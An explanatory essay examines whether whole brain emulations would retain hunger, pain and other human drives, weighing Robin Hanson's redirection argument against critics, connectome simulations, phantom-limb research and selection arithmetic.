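# Would emulated minds keep hunger, pain, sleep and human motives?

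## What an em is and what the question asks

An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to respond much as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson uses the word as shorthand for a whole brain emulation. He describes making one by scanning a human brain to record the features of its cells and the connections between them, then building a model that processes signals according to those features and connections. A good enough model turns the same inputs into nearly the same outputs as the original brain. People could talk with it and persuade it to take a job.

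Human brains have drives such as hunger, pain, tiredness, lust and a fear of death. A drive here means a brain system that senses a need and pushes behaviour towards meeting it. The question is whether an em, or emulated mind, would keep these drives even though it has no stomach or skin. Hanson argued that ems able to change themselves would keep hunger and pain and use them for new purposes. His critics replied that a mind in a datacentre needs neither. The disagreement is partly real, but it also arises because the two sides are picturing different ems or different functions of hunger.

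### How far brain emulation has got

Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the goal. They reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour at some chosen level of detail; they call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. For the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 300 neurons, models that join a nervous system to a simulated body reproduce basic behaviour such as zigzag crawling. Zebrafish modellers have mostly worked on single circuits in the larva. Models of the adult fruit fly's whole brain predict how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. Work on mice and humans remains at the proof-of-concept stage. It includes models of patches of cortex with partly guessed wiring,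 and human-scale runs on supercomputers that mainly test whether the hardware can run models that large. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses measures about a cubic millimetre. Across all these species, most models still leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling by which substances such as dopamine change how whole circuits respond.

The effects of that omission are easiest to see in simulations of the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a network of 127,400 neurons from a map of the adult fly's wiring. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Of the 164 predictions they could check in living flies, 91% held, or 84% without one large screen in which most cell types had no effect. Their model has no internal state and no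 long-range neuropeptides, and each neuron stays silent until something stimulates it. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the same model steering a virtual fly that walks to food, grooms off virtual dust and eats. The company concedes that internal state, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing, and that hunger and satiety change how a real fly responds. Walking is also weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington trained a network with a worm's wiring to walk a fly's body. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, by Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), meets that objection better because they trained nothing. Their simulated fly reached 95% of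 the odour sources with the measured wiring of brain and nerve cord and 18% with shuffled wiring, although a hand-written rule turned the network's output into steering. Like the other simulated flies, theirs cannot be hungry, and they list "no neuromodulation, no spontaneous activity" among their assumptions.

A human em with the same gaps would fail Hanson's definition, because people respond differently to the smell of bread when they are hungry than when they are full. Asking whether ems would keep human drives therefore means assuming a far better emulation than any that exists, one that captures internal states as well as wiring.

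### Hanson's scenario

Hanson assumes that this technology will arrive within roughly the next century and asks what kind of society would follow. He guesses that ems will be the first machines able to replace human workers wholesale.

Because an em is software, anyone with the file and the hardware can copy it. The copies remember the same past, then diverge as their experiences differ. Competition favours the best workers, so Hanson expects most ems to descend from about a thousand people. All the copies of one original human form a clan, which in his account is legally responsible for what its members do, regulates their behaviour and coaches them using other members' experience. A spur is a copy made for a task of a few hours, after which it ends or retires to a slow speed. Hanson thinks that most ems at any one time would be spurs.

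In Hanson's scenario, ems can run at speeds from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, and the cost of running one is proportional to its speed. The typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a person. Because ems are cheap to copy, wages fall to subsistence level, just enough to cover the hardware, energy, cooling and space an em needs to stay alive. Most ems work half their waking hours or more and can barely afford these resources, which are something like a food supply, though no part of a human brain evolved to monitor them.

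Ems spend their leisure time, and usually their working time, in virtual reality. Hanson describes it as free of intense hunger, cold, illness and pain, and says ems can eat there but don't need to. He is describing their surroundings, and comfortable surroundings give a drive less to respond to. But neither comfort nor the lack of a body removes the drive from an em's brain.

### Faithful copies, edited ems and redesigned minds

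A faithful copy is an em run as scanned, with nothing in its mind deliberately changed. Such an em keeps the capacity for hunger almost by definition. If the original person grew irritable and thought about food when his blood sugar fell, a copy that doesn't react similarly to the same signals is a poor copy. It is still an open question which signals the builders would supply in place of the body's.

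The next case is an em with a few edits. An edit is any deliberate change to an em's mind, from the equivalent of a drug dose to the removal of a brain system (Hanson's word is "tweak"). The rest of the mind stays human, so any change has to work with circuits that developed with the old drive in place. Hanson's picture of em society doesn't go far beyond such edits. He expects almost all ems to be near the range of human variation, and some of the differences he foresees need no editing. Ems might be less neurotic than people today because clans started from less neurotic people. He also suggests treating a depressed or lovesick em without edits, by going back to a version saved before the trouble began.

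An emulated mind that is free to redesign itself can discard the architecture of the scanned brain it started from and replace appetite with a simple program that tracks its resources. The question then becomes mainly about what any efficient mind needs, rather than about human drives.

People arguing about ems and hunger often switch between these cases. Those who say ems will get hungry are usually describing a faithful copy, while those who answer that software has no use for a stomach are usually describing a redesigned mind, so both can be right. The remaining disagreement is over the em with a few edits, and whether its editors would delete a drive or redirect it, keeping the system and its motivating force but connecting it to a different need. This middle stage could be short for humans but long for ems. Hanson gives the early em era only a year or two on the calendar, which a typical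 em would experience as millennia.

The answer also depends on who does the editing. An em that edits itself has to live with the result, and may keep a drive it dislikes because it regards the drive as part of who it is. A clan has to protect its reputation and limit its legal liability, so it has reason to worry about side effects that appear after years in a small fraction of copies. An employer who hires a spur for an afternoon has much less reason to worry, and would benefit from a worker who feels no fatigue for four hours even if the same edit would harm a mind over a decade. Someone who holds a stolen copy can edit it without asking. Hanson expects ems to fear the theft of their minds more than the death of any one copy, partly because a thief could torture the stolen copy.

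No one has to intend the final outcome, either. Through selection, versions of a mind that earn or copy more come to make up more of the population. If one clan tries an edit out of vanity and the edited members happen to earn more, the edit spreads.

### Information, push and feeling

Hunger in a person carries information about how much energy the body has in reserve. It also makes food more attractive and other plans less compelling, and it has a feeling, usually an unpleasant one. These three things occur together so reliably that one word covers them all, but they can occur separately.

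People can know they need something without feeling any urge to get it. Someone with flu can know she has not eaten since yesterday and still not want food. An em might similarly calculate from its bank balance that it can pay for nine more days of hardware, yet feel no urge to earn more.

The fly models are the opposite case, with a push to eat but no information about whether the animal needs food. Shiu and colleagues had found in earlier work that hunger in a living fly acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the cells they send signals to, so the fly's response to the same drop of sugar changes with its need. Their model omits that need. When its sugar neurons are stimulated strongly enough, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fires, and nothing in the network registers whether the animal has just eaten.

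Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, extended the same split from hunger to punishment. He added a learning rule to the model of Shiu and colleagues to teach it to avoid an odour. The model has no sensors for pain or shock, so he drove 12 dopamine neurons directly while the odour was present, since activating those neurons works as punishment in real flies. After 30 trials, the response to the odour in the output neurons that promote approach had fallen from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes a second. When he connected the model to a simulated body, punishment on arrival at the odour made the fly walk more slowly towards it, although there was no damage to detect. The result depends on a learning rule and several settings that Asis chose himself, and he ran it on only one simulated brain, but it convincingly demonstrates that the motivating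 part of punishment can run without the sensing part.

Feeling is harder to isolate because nobody can measure it directly. The roundworm *C. elegans* gives some reason to think that information and push can occur without feeling. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how the worm, when its food disappears, first searches nearby with sharp turns and then ranges more widely, and how it becomes inactive for a long time after eating its fill. These are recognisable signs of hunger and satiety in an animal with 300 neurons, but few people would say with confidence that the worm feels hungry. Feeling might also occur with little information or push. An em that eats in virtual reality for pleasure could choose to feel hungry for the meal even though it was not short of food, and could switch the feeling off at will.

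The question "would ems keep hunger?" has at least three answers. An editor might leave hunger intact. Another might keep the information that hunger or pain carries and the motivation to act on it, but try to remove the unpleasantness. A third might keep only the information.

### If ems feel nothing

People disagree about whether ems would feel anything. Hanson mostly leaves the question aside, and the economist Bryan Caplan objected to this in a 2016 Econlib post about Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Caplan starts from the problem of other minds, which is that we observe only our own feelings and have to infer everyone else's. The inference is easy to get wrong because many objects express feelings without having any, such as diaries, films, recordings and video games that respond to the player. A machine that acts as though it has feelings might also have none. If that is true of ems,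 Caplan argues, talk of their welfare is nonsense, and giving up human welfare for their sake would be a terrible mistake.

Caplan's examples are weaker against ems than against other kinds of machine, because an em copies the processes that lead a person to say something, while a diary reproduces only what she said. Zanichelli and colleagues also use a diary to explain how emulation differs from imitation. A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one. A true emulation would hold the memory itself or report that it was gone. Two of Caplan's readers offered thought experiments about whether copying the process is enough to produce a mind, though neither settles the question. Tom Davies challenged Caplan to say at which neuron consciousness would stop if a brain were replaced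 with an emulation one neuron at a time. Matt Skene defended Caplan with the philosopher Ned Block's case of the Chinese nation, in which the people of China copy the activity of a brain's synapses by passing radio signals to one another. That arrangement also reproduces the process, and Block thought it odd to suppose that it has a mind.

Claims about function can be tested without settling whether ems are conscious. Suppose Caplan is right and an em that seems to be in agony feels nothing. An experimenter could still observe whether an em without hunger lets its hardware payments lapse, or whether an em without pain repeats its mistakes. The reason for caring would change, though, because removing an em's pain would be a matter of engineering and would not relieve anyone's suffering.

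## Hanson's argument that ems would redirect hunger and pain

Hanson's claim is about what hunger and pain do, so most of it holds even if Caplan is right and ems feel nothing. He made it in *True Em Grit*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, in early January 2011. The date follows from his reference to George Will's "latest" column, *This year, too tired to exercise self control?*, which the Austin Daily Herald printed on 6 January.

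Most of the post is about character. Hanson thinks that farming required far more self-control than foraging, and that people have drifted back towards forager attitudes as they have grown rich. He expected the farmers' grit to return among ems because they would be poor and compete hard. His remarks about hunger and pain are part of his argument for this prediction.

### The steps of the argument

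Ems don't eat, but they need resources. Their bodies and minds will also accumulate defects and errors, even if the defects aren't biological. Hanson infers that it would be "functional" for ems to redirect their hunger systems to track the resources they have to collect, and their pain systems to detect defects. By "functional" he seems to mean useful to an em that has to compete to make a living.

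Hanson extends the argument to other drives. Ems might, "if possible", redirect their needs for sex and children towards em-style reproduction, which mostly means copying. An em that needs rest without shutting down might enjoy vivid daydreams, though Hanson thinks it would do better to daydream about variations on its own life than about completely alien ones. Ems would spend much of their leisure bonding with others and showing off their ability and loyalty. Hanson concludes from this that hunger, pain, desire and even deep frustration would be part of an em's life, because feeling them is useful. He thinks ems might still be happy on average, with a grittier kind of happiness than ours.

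The premise about resources holds for ems as a population, because someone has to pay for the hardware. It is less certain for individual ems. A spur whose employer has already paid for its four hours of computing has no resources to collect or run out of. The premise about defects also needs some qualification. Computers can check an em's stored file for corruption and restore it from a backup, which no one can do with a cut hand. But these checks would not find defects such as a learned bad habit or the mental rigidity that can come with age.

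Hanson's conclusion is tentative. He writes that redirection "would be functional" and that ems "might" do it, and he opens his conclusion with "If so". He also gives no argument for the step from systems that track a need to feelings about that need.

### No stomach, and luxury for almost nothing

Hanson was answering readers who had told him that em poverty wouldn't be so bad. They argued that luxurious games and virtual worlds would cost a tiny fraction of the cost of running an em, and that ems needn't feel hunger or pain because they would have no food, illness or biological bodies.

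The point about luxury goes back at least to September 2009, when Caplan raised it on Econlib. Hanson had been arguing that growth must eventually run into the supply of atoms and that incomes would then fall back towards subsistence. Caplan replied that economics is about value, not matter, and asked why everyone couldn't preside over a simulated utopia if people accept virtual goods as substitutes for real ones. Hanson answered that the galaxy holds about 10^70 atoms, so if the economy grew by a factor of 10^200, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. In a follow-up on Econlib, Caplan imagined a universe containing one person and a very good virtual reality machine, in which whatever the person thinks happens, and asked why we shouldn't call his standard of living infinitely higher than ours. In 2011 a reader named Roger added in an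 Econlib comment thread that virtual reality is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others. If so, a designer would need to build a palace only once for a billion ems to live in it.

Caplan imagines a universe with only one person, but ems can copy themselves. A reader called Matt raised this objection under Caplan's first post, arguing that computing capacity is finite, so people must eventually choose between running more minds and running better scenery for existing ones. He expected them to want faster thinking too. Tyler Cowen, another economist, suggested under the same post that Caplan was helping Hanson's case, since virtual people might be the easiest people to produce. In another Overcoming Bias thread, about a future full of poor descendants, Hanson pointed out that economists define "poor" relative to subsistence. Cheap luxury makes poverty more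 pleasant, but an em living in a palace still has to pay for its hardware and could be deleted after one missed payment.

The point about bodies is harder to answer. The parts of the brain that produce hunger rely on signals from a gut and a bloodstream, so an em's builders have to supply a substitute. They could easily supply a constant signal that means "fed and unhurt". The em would keep its capacity for hunger but never feel hungry, and nobody would have to alter its mind. Redirecting hunger takes more work, because someone has to measure the em's finances and translate them into signals that the old circuits treat as a falling energy supply. The commenters' outcome could therefore come about by default, while Hanson has to explain why anyone would do the extra work to produce his.

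### From useful to likely

People generally can't feel high blood pressure, though it would be useful if they could. A useful trait appears only if someone chooses it or selection favours it.

Hanson writes as though ems would themselves choose to redirect hunger and pain, but some ems would choose otherwise. One reader commenting on his post imagined retiring as an em. In his time off, he would give himself the effects of recreational drugs no one has yet imagined, and when it was time to work he would make himself love the work, like Sisyphus. An em editing itself for comfort has little reason to install a new kind of hunger, but a clan or an employer might install one in its workers if it raised their output.

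Selection could redirect hunger and pain without anyone's approval. Hanson seems to have had selection in mind. In the comments on an earlier post about farmers and foragers, a reply that appears to be his says he was assuming ems win and "asking what kinds of ems win". Randal Koene, who works on brain emulation, argued more generally in *Embracing competitive developments* (2011) that under competition at every scale, a thinking entity's strongest requirement is a consistent reward mechanism oriented towards survival. He also expected some minds to learn to modify that mechanism to get more reward. If he is right, selection would work against those that modified it in ways that made them stop earning. That is a reason to expect ems to keep some kind of drive, though not necessarily hunger.

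If one version of a mind gains 5% more copies than its rivals in each round of copying, the ratio of its copies to theirs grows by a factor of 1.05 per round. For selection to raise that version from 1% of the population to 99%, the ratio must grow 9,801-fold, from 1:99 to 99:1. That would take about 188 rounds (log 9,801 / log 1.05).

How long that takes depends on the length of a cycle. Hanson expects the em economy to double at least every month, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of *The Age of Em*. A cycle might be one such doubling. It might also be a single task, if employers choose after each task which em to copy for the next. A task that takes a person four hours would take about 14 seconds for an em running a thousand times faster.

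| Extra copies per cycle | Cycles to go from 1% to 99% | If a cycle is a month | If a cycle is a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 77 years | 3.7 hours |
| 5% | 188 | 16 years | 45 minutes |
| 20% | 50 | 4 years | 12 minutes |

With monthly cycles, a version with a 5% advantage would grow from 1% of the population to only about 3% in two years, by which time the em era might be over. The same version would become dominant within hours if each cycle lasted only one task.

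Hunger probably belongs with the slow cycles. It would help an em keep up its payments over a long stretch, but an em on a four-hour task has no chance to fall behind. Pain might help sooner, because a worker can make a mistake and catch it within the same task. So if selection favours Hanson's redirected drives at all, it could well favour redirected pain long before redirected hunger.

The calculation also assumes that the advantage stays constant and that nothing else about the competing minds matters. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. If most ems descend from about a thousand people, their clans will differ in ability, perhaps by far more than 5%, and a useful edit could disappear because the clan that adopted it was less good at its job. Replying to Hanson, the blog Unenumerated (2009) suggested that selection might not prevail, because culture might keep changing faster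 than genes and so keep overcoming genetic adaptation. The post conceded that computerised minds might reproduce quickly enough to evolve as fast as culture does, which would remove culture's lead.

### A drive against a display

Even if selection has time to work, Hanson still has to show that a redirected drive beats the alternatives. The easiest alternative to beat is an em that ignores its finances.

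People pay rent today without an organ for sensing rent. They check their bank balance, worry about it, and remember relatives who were evicted. A faithful copy of a person would keep those habits, so a display showing how many days of hardware it could afford would give it the information it needs, and its habits would supply a fair amount of motivation. To be useful, redirected hunger would have to add something to that, and redirected pain would have to work better than an error log, a running record of faults that an em or its manager can read.

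A small difference between these rivals would decide which survives. If ems with redirected hunger gained 5% more copies per cycle than careless ems, and ems with a good display gained 6% more, both kinds would soon replace the careless ones. The ems with displays would then replace the hungry ones, taking about 970 cycles to grow from 1% to 99% of the two groups combined. Hanson shows only that redirected hunger would be useful, so it could still disappear if a display worked slightly better.

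A good argument for Hanson's proposal, which he doesn't make in the post, is that an em can read a number on a display and do nothing about it, while hunger usually gets some attention even though it competes with everything else in a human mind. Every scanned brain already has the machinery for turning a shortage into effort, and connecting it to a new measurement may be easier than building a reliable substitute. But a display is exact, it doesn't disrupt concentration, and the em can close it. For many ems, automatic payment would work better than either hunger or a display, since the landlord could take the rent before the em received its wages.

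Hungry workers may also cause trouble. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that people have almost never accepted growing poorer peacefully, and asked what would stop ems from starting a new French Revolution. An employer might reasonably prefer workers who managed their finances well without having strong feelings about them.

### Would contented ems come first?

Many of Hanson's commenters thought hungry ems would never exist, because their makers would produce happy slaves first. One of them, in the Overcoming Bias thread, called it a no-brainer that people would tweak em motives almost immediately. He asked readers to imagine neurosurgeons who could operate with atomic precision, get immediate reports from the patient, undo any change at once, and compare the result with an identical untouched brain. He thought they would need weeks at most to design a person with whatever motives they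 wanted. He said the em would feel as if it had swallowed "software Prozac" and suddenly found great joy in designing weapons. He saw no reason to make a working em that doesn't love its work, and thought that making one might even be immoral.

In a note added to the post, Hanson agreed that people would probably try direct modification and that it would probably make ems somewhat more cooperative, but he guessed that its contribution would be minor. He thought that choosing a few people to copy out of billions would produce much bigger differences between ems and humans. The selection would mostly be for very high ability. Relatively little selection would be needed for willingness to accept low incomes and regimented work, because farming had already selected humans for the flexibility to tolerate both.

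A rough calculation supports him on this. Picking the top thousand of eight billion people on a single trait that follows a bell curve would yield people about 5.2 standard deviations above average. Suppose recruiters also looked for willingness to work hard for little, but gave ability five times as much weight. If the two traits were unrelated, the recruits would be about 5.1 standard deviations above average in ability and 1.0 in willingness. The recruiters would give up a tenth of a standard deviation of ability for a much more willing workforce. Real traits may not follow a bell curve that far out, but the loss of ability is small enough to leave plenty of room for error.

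That addresses the happy slaves fairly well, at least as a reason to expect human-like workers early on, but it doesn't address redirected hunger. Recruiters can find people who eat little or tolerate pain, but nobody has ever had hunger that tracks hardware rent. Only an edit, or deliberately rewiring the inputs to the hunger circuits, could produce it.

Hanson's note therefore creates a problem for his own argument. If direct modification stays minor, redirected drives will be rare, but if it becomes easy, editors could also make the commenters' contented workers. His forecast works best if editors can connect an old drive to a new signal but can't yet make someone love weapons design. The technology could plausibly pass through that stage, since changing an input sounds simpler than rewriting a motive, but the stage may not last long. Hanson would have to explain why ems whose hunger had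 been useful then would keep it afterwards.

### Whether the em or the clan competes

Hanson's argument seems to be about individual ems, each of which has to pay its own rent. Carl Shulman had already argued, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

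Much of the advantage comes from avoiding tiredness and boredom. Human output varies a great deal with fatigue, distraction and repetition. A superorganism could save an emulation at its most productive moment, copy that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Unlike emulations that cared about their own survival, members of a superorganism would not object to being deleted. Once wages had fallen to subsistence, even a modest advantage would let the superorganism outbid other emulations for hardware, and those who depended on wages could no longer afford to exist.

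For a group like that, hunger in the individual worker is mostly a nuisance. The worker starts from a rested and comfortable saved state and ends before it has time to run short of anything. A drive to secure hardware for itself would give it a reason to resist deletion. The group still has bills to pay, but a few copies could handle its accounts, and if redirected hunger has any use in a superorganism, it might be only in those copies. Their hunger would have to respond to the group's reserves and not to their own prospects.

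Shulman also describes how a superorganism could find out which edits work. It could alter thousands or millions of copies to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most of the altered copies to be impaired or mentally ill, and a few to be more productive. The group would delete the failures and build the next generation from the successes. Some improvements would suit only the mind they came from, and would become more or less common as that mind's clan did. Others would also work in unrelated emulations, so they could spread on their own merits, which is roughly what selection requires.

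This sort of search could find Hanson's redirected hunger, but it could equally well find that having no hunger works better. Shulman warns that competition might force everyone to adopt changes that raise output but increase the risk of insanity or altered values. He cites Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which includes the Mindless Outsourcers scenario, for the worry that unrestrained competition among emulations could remove happiness, humour and even conscious experience. Shulman thinks a sufficiently powerful coordinating authority could prevent this, in which case the authority's preferences would matter more than anyone's productivity.

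One reader of Hanson's post raised Shulman's paper with him. Another, while disputing whether ems' desires would mostly go unmet, admitted assuming that selection acts on the single em. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, where he doubted that sharing values is as easy as Shulman supposes. Organisms and firms share values a good deal on a small scale but much less on a large one. A group that kept returning to one central copy would lose what its members had learned in different jobs, and pushing human minds towards total loyalty would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He thought that property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains without any of this. An em could agree before its creation to start life with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay.

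Those terms would make hunger useful again. Hanson compares the em to a farmer who faces starvation if he can't get enough food from his land. An em whose life depends on the balance of its own account has every reason to track that balance. But Hanson also concedes to Shulman that all the workers on some range of tasks might be copies of one intensely trained em. A labour market could include both long-lived ems who manage their own money and spurs who never have any. The case for redirected hunger applies to the long-lived ems, so if most ems at any moment are spurs, as Hanson expects, it doesn't apply to most ems.

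### The post and the book

Five years after the post, Hanson appeared to say the opposite in *The Age of Em*. *Reason* quotes him as writing that ems in virtual reality will "never experience hunger, disease, or intense pain". Yet most ems in the book still earn subsistence wages.

A January 2015 comment in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, helps to connect the two. Another participant addresses the commenter as Robin, and he is almost certainly Hanson. He wrote that ems might be poor in the sense of having to work long hours, but would have no pain, hunger or cold "unless they wanted them". Someone objected that ems who cared about comfort would lose out to ems who were indifferent to it and put all their mental capacity into the job. The commenter replied that surroundings could be luxurious without being overly distracting.

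The obvious way to reconcile the texts is to read them as describing different kinds of hunger. The book's promise concerns an em's surroundings, while the post concerns a drive that someone has connected to a new need. An em could sit in a beautiful virtual office, never think about food, and still feel a pang when its account ran low. The word "intense" allows for mild pain, and "unless they wanted them" allows for an em that wants the warning.

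Whether this works depends on what level the redirected drive tries to restore. Ems on subsistence wages have hardly any savings. If their hunger responded to low reserves, a typical em would feel it almost all the time, so the claim that ems never experience hunger would be false. An em in steady work might not notice the hunger for years if it responded only to missed payments. This second version is compatible with the book but much harder to reconcile with the "deep frustration" that Hanson thought useful in 2011.

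## What a copied brain keeps, and how easily it could be edited

In 2011 Hanson argued that ems would keep hunger and pain because these drives are useful. He later gave a different reason when the science writer John Horgan asked him, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, where the desires of artificial minds would come from. Hanson answered that ems would inherit theirs from the "spaghetti code that evolution gave humans", so they would have mostly the same desires as people, even desires that were no longer useful. Programmers call a program spaghetti code when it is so tangled that changing one part breaks others. On this view, an em might still feel hunger because nobody could work out how to remove it.

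### Missing limbs that still hurt

If a faithfully copied brain has no stomach or skin, its hunger and pain circuits lose their usual inputs, but losing a body part doesn't reliably end the pain in it. Phantom limb pain, which is pain felt in a missing limb, is clearly common among amputees, though the exact figure is uncertain. *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain* (Limakatso, Bedwell and colleagues, 2020) pooled 39 data sets covering 12,738 amputees and estimated that 64% had it (95% confidence interval 60% to 68%). Estimates from single studies ranged from under 30% to 85.6%, and none of the studies used a measure that researchers had shown to be valid and reliable for this purpose. But the four studies with the lowest risk of bias gave an estimate of 63%, and a later survey from a Heidelberg registry, *Pain After Lower Limb Amputations*, found phantom pain in 210 of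 360 patients (58%).

Phantom limb pain doesn't prove that a brain can hurt without input, because cut nerves in the stump can keep firing, and Limakatso and colleagues list stump pain as a risk factor. They also list persistent pain before the amputation, which suggests that prolonged pain may leave a trace in the nervous system. An em's builders could leave out the signals from damaged nerves. It would be harder to remove any changes that years of pain had made to the scanned brain, so a person with chronic back pain might still feel it as an em.

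Perhaps the unused circuits would waste away. Neuroscientists long believed that something similar happened in the primary somatosensory cortex, a strip of the brain that holds a map of the body. When monkeys lost a finger or the feeling in an arm, the matching part of the map began to respond to body parts next to it on the map, such as the face. Brain scans of human amputees seemed to show the same change. But those scans compared amputees with other people, so nobody knew what each amputee's map had looked like before the amputation.

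Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, followed the same people through the operation. Over seven years they found 18 candidates who were about to lose a hand, tested six beforehand, and completed the study with three. They scanned all three twice before the amputation and again three and six months after it, then scanned one at 18 months and another at five years. For comparison, they scanned 16 people who had both arms, four times each over a similar six-month period. In the scanner, participants tapped one finger at a time, pursed their lips and curled their toes. After the operation, the three amputees tried to move the fingers of the missing hand, which they could all still feel.

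The researchers trained a classifier on scans from before the amputation to tell which of two fingers a person was moving, then tested it on scans of them moving their phantom fingers. Guessing would have been right half the time. The classifier was right about 90% of the time for the participant scanned 18 months after the amputation, and did about as well for the one whose last scan was at six months. It was right 67% of the time at five years for a participant who already had poor control of the hand before losing it. Activity from the lips had not spread into the hand area in any of them. The maps also resembled those of 26 people who had lost a hand or arm an average of 23.5 years earlier. *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues, 2016) likewise found that maps of individual fingers last for decades after an amputation.

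The study had only three participants, and some comparisons showed slight losses of detail. The participants were also trying to move their missing fingers, and Schone and colleagues think that these outgoing commands can maintain the map without signals from the hand. An em with no stomach may have no equivalent way to keep its hunger circuits active. The study also concerned the cortex, while hunger depends heavily on the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. So it can't show that hunger circuits would survive decades without a gut, though it does remove the best-known reason for expecting them to fade.

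### The signals a body would have to send

In their roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom describe an emulation as three linked programs that simulate the brain, a body that sends it nerve signals, and the surroundings. They think an emulation could run briefly with only a minimal body, but they consider a body important for longer runs. They cite a finding that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days.

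Many of the signals are chemical. Blood brings the brain nutrients, hormones, salts and dissolved gases, most of which people notice only when they act on regions such as the hypothalamus to produce hunger or thirst. Sandberg and Bostrom say the human body has roughly 2,000 to 2,500 kinds of small molecule. A simulation would need to include those that pass from the blood into the brain. Their levels mostly change over seconds or longer, so modelling them would take little computing power compared with modelling the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom think fairly simple models of nutrients and hormones would be enough to produce a realistic response to hunger and eating.

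Other signals travel along nerves. The simulated body would have to report the stretch of a full stomach and the change in blood pressure with each heartbeat. The roadmap suggests giving every virtual object a temperature that activates the em's heat and cold receptors on contact. Too much force or heat would activate the pain receptors, but Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that nobody needs to simulate the pain of inflammation. They worry more about the nerve cells outside the brain. The spinal cord does some learning of its own, so an em scanned from the neck up would lose some control over its body. It might adapt to a generic spinal cord, but that could take months of subjective time, during which its simulated body would be more or less paralysed. They raise a similar concern about the clusters of nerve cells that help to run the internal organs.

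Newer work hasn't settled how much of this an em needs. Zanichelli and colleagues include hormones and neuropeptides among the signals that builders of an embodied emulation must encode, and report that experts still disagree about whether a faithful emulation requires the whole body. Researchers also have little data on neuromodulators and neuropeptides across whole brains. Nobody yet has a full list of the signals a simulated body must send to the brain, though simulating the body may take little compute.

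### A constant all-clear

Builders who wanted to send a constant "fed and unhurt" signal would need to choose its values with care, because the brain can respond to a missing signal as a sign of trouble. For example, it responds to a lack of leptin, a hormone made by fat tissue, as it would to starvation. People born unable to make leptin are intensely hungry however much fat they carry. A builder who left leptin out because an em has no fat could produce a ravenous em.

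If its builders set its simulated body signals to well-chosen values, an em probably wouldn't grow hungry from lack of energy or feel pain when its virtual body fell. But people also want food because they smell bread or because it is one o'clock, and steady blood sugar wouldn't necessarily stop that. Controlling body signals also wouldn't stop pain that now depends more on changes in the brain than on signals from the body. An em that was always full might also get little pleasure from eating. For it to enjoy dinner, its builders would have to let its energy signals fall before the meal and rise after it, as they do in a living person.

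Nobody knows what years of constant signals would do to a human brain. Many synapses, the junctions between neurons, temporarily weaken or strengthen with repeated use, so a constant input needn't have a constant effect. An em might gradually start to treat "full" as normal and feel hungry at a level slightly below it.

An em whose simulated body always signals that it is fed still has intact hunger circuits, so anyone who controls that body could make the em feel starved by changing a few numbers. A thief could do this out of malice, or a landlord over late rent.

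The landlord's version is close to Hanson's redirected hunger. An em could link its simulated blood sugar to its bank balance without anyone understanding the hypothalamus, but when money ran short, it would want food. Unless it learned that earning money ended the hunger, someone would have to work inside the brain to connect its hunger to a different goal.

### Old code without the source

Hanson expects work on the brain's internals to be slow. In 2016 he argued about this on a future-technology mailing list with Rafal Smigrodzki, who had spent several years on a failed search for genes that wire part of the brain. Hanson compared the brain to object code, the machine instructions a computer produces by translating what programmers wrote. Object code runs, but it lacks the names and comments that explain what each part is for. He thought even 100 megabytes of tangled object code could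 take a very long time to figure out.

Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, accepted this for only part of the brain. He described the midbrain and everything below it as tangled and fixed in detail by the genes. He thought the cortex was highly modular, meaning that people can study and change its parts fairly independently. He also thought it probably ran one fairly uniform algorithm and got most of its complexity from learning. He compared it to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and expected a description of AlphaGo's learning method to be many times shorter than a description of the trained system after millions of games.

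The argument resumed in June, over whether anyone could build a generic human mind by extracting what all brains have in common. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, compared this to abstracting a general financial system from dozens of decades-old programs that do similar jobs and are all in object code, which he said would be very hard. Smigrodzki replied that the comparison didn't fit because brains are minor variations on a theme, whole sciences describe them, and they organise themselves from a small number of principles. He also pointed to brain-machine interfaces, which can move a limb using a few hundred electrodes and some software while bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal cord.

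Hanson kept his view, saying that if learning was the important difference, his readers could imagine old statistical programs instead, since those also learn from data and would be just as hard to abstract from. He added that nobody knew the brain was more modular than ordinary software, or that its few principles would work without a mass of detail about how the brain carries them out. He thought a single example from brain-machine interfaces didn't establish either claim.

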